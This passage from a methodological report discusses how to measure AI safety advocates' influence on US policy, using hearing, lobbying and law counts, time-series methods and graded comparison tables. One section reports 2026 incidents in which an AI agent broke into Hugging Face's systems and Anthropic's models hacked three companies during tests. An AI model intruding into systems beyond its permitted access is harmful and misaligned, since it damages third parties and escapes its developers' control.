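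A group's share of AI lobbyists can shrink without the group losing influence, because many of the new AI lobbyists work for hospitals, retailers or banks, which may have no view on frontier AI. Counting the lobbyists who worked on the same bill would be a better measure, but disclosure forms are often too vague for that.

For other indicators, researchers can use the annual totals in two reports from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A dash marks a year without a stated figure.

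| Annual total | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What it can normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | — | 102 | Testimony by safety advocates |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | — | 171 | 221 | — | Bills on catastrophic risk |
| AI laws enacted by states | — | 49 | 131 | 150 | State safety laws |
| Federal AI regulations | — | 25 | 59 | 58 | Federal rules on frontier models |
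| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | — | 1,557 | 1,889 | — | Catastrophic-risk language worldwide, roughly |

If one of the 18 witnesses in 2022 had been a safety advocate, advocates would have needed about seven of the 131 in 2023 to keep the same share. The 2026 report has no section on federal bills or legislative mentions, so both series stop at 2024. None of the totals helps with appointments or elections, so researchers would have to compare appointments with the number of similar posts governments filled, and election victories with the number forecast.

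Safety laws' share of all AI laws is also a poor measure of influence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made up only about 1% of the state AI laws enacted in 2025, but either could matter more than dozens of laws on chatbots or faked images. Stanford HAI itself warns that the volume of legislation does not measure its significance.

### New people in power

In 2022 Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. By 2025 Republicans held all three, and in January 2027 Democrats will take over both chambers. Each change puts different people in charge of scheduling hearings. EESI's *On the Hill in 2025*, a review of climate and energy hearings by an environmental policy group, notes that the number and subjects of hearings may reflect a change of administration or congressional leadership.

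The mix of witnesses at AI hearings changed as the majorities in Congress changed. Industry supplied 28% of witnesses in the 2021–22 Congress, 27% in the next and 37% in 2025. The "other" category, which includes civil society and non-profits, rose from 28% to 33% and then 38%, while the shares of academics and government officials fell. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although its chart shows "other" one point ahead. A safety group could cite the ten-point rise in "other" as progress, but industry's share rose nine points over the same period.

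One remedy is to compare years within the same Congress, but such comparisons span two years at most. Another is to follow only members who served throughout the period. Lau and colleagues report that House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, with more than two dozen members. Two of its three co-chairs, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, were already on the January list of members concerned about AGI. The caucus would be better evidence that members changed their minds if it also attracted long-serving members who had previously ignored the subject. However, long-serving members tend to hold safe seats, and a study that follows only them will miss any influence advocates gained by helping to elect newcomers.

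Hearing counts will soon become a less reliable measure of advocates' access. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings and document requests on AI safety incidents from early 2027, because Democrats will control the committees. The number of hearings could therefore jump even if advocates have no more access than before.

### Changed definitions

Two counts of state AI laws give very different growth rates for 2025. Stanford HAI's total rose by 15%, from 131 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports a 45% increase, from 99 to 144. Stanford HAI counts only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses any that regulate "automated decision systems" without using the phrase. Comparing MultiState's 2024 figure with Stanford HAI's 2025 figure would give a misleading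 growth rate of 52%.

Comparing editions of a single publication can be just as misleading. Stanford HAI's 2025 report counts 27 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024, while its 2026 report counts 25 from 2016 to 2025. The total fell because the newer report uses a different source and method, not because Congress repealed two laws.

The best remedy is to recount the whole period under one definition. Tanglis and O'Grady did this when they added data centres to Public Citizen's earlier search terms, so their figures for past years are higher than those in its 2024 report. If a recount is impossible, researchers can link two series through a year that both cover:

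linked figure = old figure × (new count for the shared year ÷ old count for the shared year)

Hatz and colleagues counted 88 AI bills in Congress for 2022 and 181 for 2023, whereas Stanford HAI's 2025 report gives 171 for 2023. Linking the two series at 2023 adjusts the 2022 figure to 88 × 171 ÷ 181, or about 83. There were therefore about 2.7 times as many bills in 2024 as in 2022, rather than the 2.5 times obtained from the unadjusted figure. Linking assumes that the two methods differ by the same proportion every year, which is unlikely when vocabulary is changing or a government has renamed an institute and given it new work.

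Linking also can't correct a category that combines policies with opposite aims. The number of federal AI regulations fell only from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, but the 2025 total includes President Trump's orders to remove Biden's AI rules and to challenge state AI laws. Researchers therefore need to record whether each regulation tightens or loosens control.

### Numbers that funders reward

A measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a group briefs 50 legislators in its first year, and 15 of them later ask a parliamentary question about AI risk. Its funders praise the number of briefings, so the next year it briefs 150 legislators, choosing those who are easiest to meet. Again, 15 ask a question. The number of briefings has tripled, but the share of briefed legislators who asked a question has fallen from 30% to 10%.

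Funders could reward something that advocates do not control or report themselves, or ask officials to confirm a random sample of the meetings that advocates claim. They could also wait until the end of a grant before choosing which results to examine. But advocates can adapt to almost any measure. For example, a friendly legislator will often ask a question that a group has written. Votes and laws are harder to arrange, but they are so rare that a group could do good work for years without affecting one.

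### The AI intrusions of 2026

News can change officials' positions without advocates' help. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI said the agent was its own (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. In September there were more disclosures, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and the company's chief executive called for slower development.

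| Official | Before the disclosures | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Asked developers in June 2026 to submit new models for voluntary review | Called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September; signed a voluntary accord on 29 September |
| Senator Ted Cruz | Championed a ban on state AI regulation in 2025 | Worked on a federal AI safety bill in September |
| Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Introduced an AI bill in November 2023 | Began revising it with Cruz |
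| Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Released a draft with audits and incident reports on 4 June 2026 | Introduced similar duties in the FRONTIER Act on 23 July |

Trump's words changed more than his policy. The June order (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and the September accord were both voluntary. His administration had also considered going further before the July disclosures. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes reports from early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model, that the administration was considering requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models.

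Cruz seems to have changed his position the most. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) cites a Politico report that drafts of the senators' bill would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating harm from their models. But Cruz already wanted to override state laws, and a federal law could do that, so he may have changed his method more than his aim.

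Some bills that followed the disclosures were probably not a response to them. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, but he had probably written it earlier. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, is more clearly a response because they cited the attack on Hugging Face.

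The disclosures had less effect on what Congress passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House committee had approved 11 bills drawn mostly from the June draft, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The intrusions coincided with more proposals and investigations, but not with a binding federal law.

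### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a way to estimate an event's effect when the outcome was already changing. Researchers measure the outcome many times before and after the event, then fit this equation:

outcome = starting level + trend × time + jump after the event + change in trend × time since the event

In a hypothetical example, officials make 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 statements about catastrophic AI risk in the months from January to June. Companies disclose the intrusions in July, and officials make 27, 29 and 31 statements in July, August and September. The monthly average rises from 15 to 29, so the disclosures appear to add 14 statements a month. But if the earlier trend had continued, officials would have made 22, 24 and 26 statements in those three months, so the increase above the trend is only five a month.

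Annual totals are too coarse for this method because they hide changes within the year. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) examined 28 AI hearings from 2023 and found that lawmakers began the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it favouring separate rules for different risks and sectors. Monthly counts also have problems, because Congress does not sit all year. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the Senate's summer recess lasted until 14 September in 2026, and that the House then sat for only a week before breaking until after the elections. Researchers should therefore count statements per sitting day.

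Researchers can also subtract the change in a similar issue over the same period. If hearings on AI rose by 12 and hearings on the other issue rose by five, the estimated effect would be seven additional AI hearings. The second issue needs to go through the same committees on the same calendar as AI but be unaffected by the event. Climate policy meets some of these conditions, and EESI has published yearly breakdowns of hearings since 2021. But if a Republican majority cut back climate hearings for reasons unrelated to the event, the estimated effect on AI hearings would be too high.

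Comparing countries is useful mainly for studying events that affected only one of them. A comparison between the United States and Britain might help estimate the effect of Trump's return to office, but not that of the 2026 intrusions, because politicians in both countries read the same news.

The most serious difficulty is that several shocks came close together. A time series can measure the jump in September 2026, but it can't show how much of it came from the intrusions, the approaching elections or Coxon's resignation, which helped to prompt the senators' bill. When states adopt a policy at different times, researchers can compare many states and average out other events. No such comparison is possible for AI safety advocacy, which is one movement facing one Congress, so even a carefully measured jump is weak evidence of its cause.

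The effects of advocacy and events can also depend on each other. Advocates may draft a bill that sits unread for two years until an AI attack makes a senator want one. Without the draft, the attack might have led only to speeches. In that case the advocates influenced the decision, even though it would not have happened without the attack.

### Did FTX reduce the movement's influence?

FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose more than sevenfold in 2023. The scandal therefore did not end Congress's interest in AI, but safety advocates could still have received a smaller share of the invitations. They might also have gained more access if FTX had not collapsed. For example, a ten-point gain in some measure of their access could mean that ChatGPT raised it by ten points and the collapse had no effect, or that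 ChatGPT raised it by 15 and the collapse lowered it by five.

Comparing groups within the movement would be a better test. All of them benefited from the attention to ChatGPT, but only some had taken FTX money or had close ties to effective altruism:

effect of FTX ties = change in access for groups with ties − change in access for groups without them

If groups with ties to FTX went from 4 meetings a year to 10, and similar groups without ties went from 4 to 14, the estimated effect of the ties would be four fewer meetings a year. This would underestimate the loss if the scandal made officials distrust every AI safety group, because the groups without ties would also have lost meetings. With so few groups, one successful organisation could also determine the result. FTX may have slowed the growth of the movement's access, but the present evidence is not enough to estimate by how much.

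### Why a single index would mislead

An index could combine access, appointments and enacted law into one score, but the result would depend on the weight given to each. In a hypothetical example, every indicator starts at 100 in 2024. By 2026, access has risen to 160 and enacted law to 120, while appointments have fallen to 50.

| Weights for access, appointments and law | Index in 2024 | Index in 2026 | Change |
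|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 100 | 86 | −14% |

With the weight on law fixed at 20%, the index falls whenever the weight on access is less than about 33%. A critic and a supporter of the movement could therefore honestly report opposite trends from the same data.

There are far too few AI safety laws to weight the indicators in an index by how well each predicts later laws. An index would also let extra briefings offset the loss of a law. No state had a frontier AI safety law in 2022, so an index that starts then cannot express the later gain in laws as a percentage.

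### A dated table of comparisons

To avoid these problems, the table below keeps the indicators separate. It covers figures available by 1 December 2026. A comparison is "sound" if the definition stayed the same and no known break in measurement could explain the change. It is "partial" if a break could explain some of the change, and "unsound" if the definition changed or there is no usable earlier figure.

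| Comparison | Earlier figure | Later figure | Break | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US local officials who support AI regulation | 56% (2022) | 74% (2023) | None; same question | Sound |
| States with a frontier AI safety law | 0 (2022) | 3 (2026) | None, though the laws differ in strictness | Sound |
| State laws that mention AI | 131 (2024) | 150 (2025) | None known | Sound |
| Share of federal lobbyists who report AI work | 11% (2022) | 26% (2025) | Mentioning AI became routine | Partial |
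| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 102 (2025) | Both chambers changed hands | Partial |
| Budget ceiling of the US institute | $10 million (2024) | $10 million (2026) | New name and mandate in 2025 | Partial |
| Director of the US institute | Permanent (2024) | Acting (November 2026) | New president, name and mandate | Partial |
| Lawmakers briefed by ControlAI | No figure (2022) | 279 (March 2026) | The group reports its own total | Unsound |
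| Members of Congress who take AGI seriously | No figure (2022) | About 20 (January 2026) | Only one survey of statements | Unsound |
| Public First's election spending | Did not exist (2022) | At least $63 million (2026) | No earlier figure | Unsound |
| Strictness of federal AI regulation, by number of rules | 59 (2024) | 58 (2025) | The later count includes orders that removed rules | Unsound |

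The grades apply only to the comparisons, and even a sound comparison does not show that advocates caused the change. The second row counts states rather than laws because a count of laws would rise whenever one state split its rules between several bills. LaCasse reported that California, for example, has since added two laws on outside assessment and auditing of AI.

Whoever updates the table should keep the old figures when a source revises its method and compare only periods of equal length. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new state AI laws by 1 July. That number should not be compared with the 150 for all of 2025, because some governors, including California's, sign many of their bills in the autumn.
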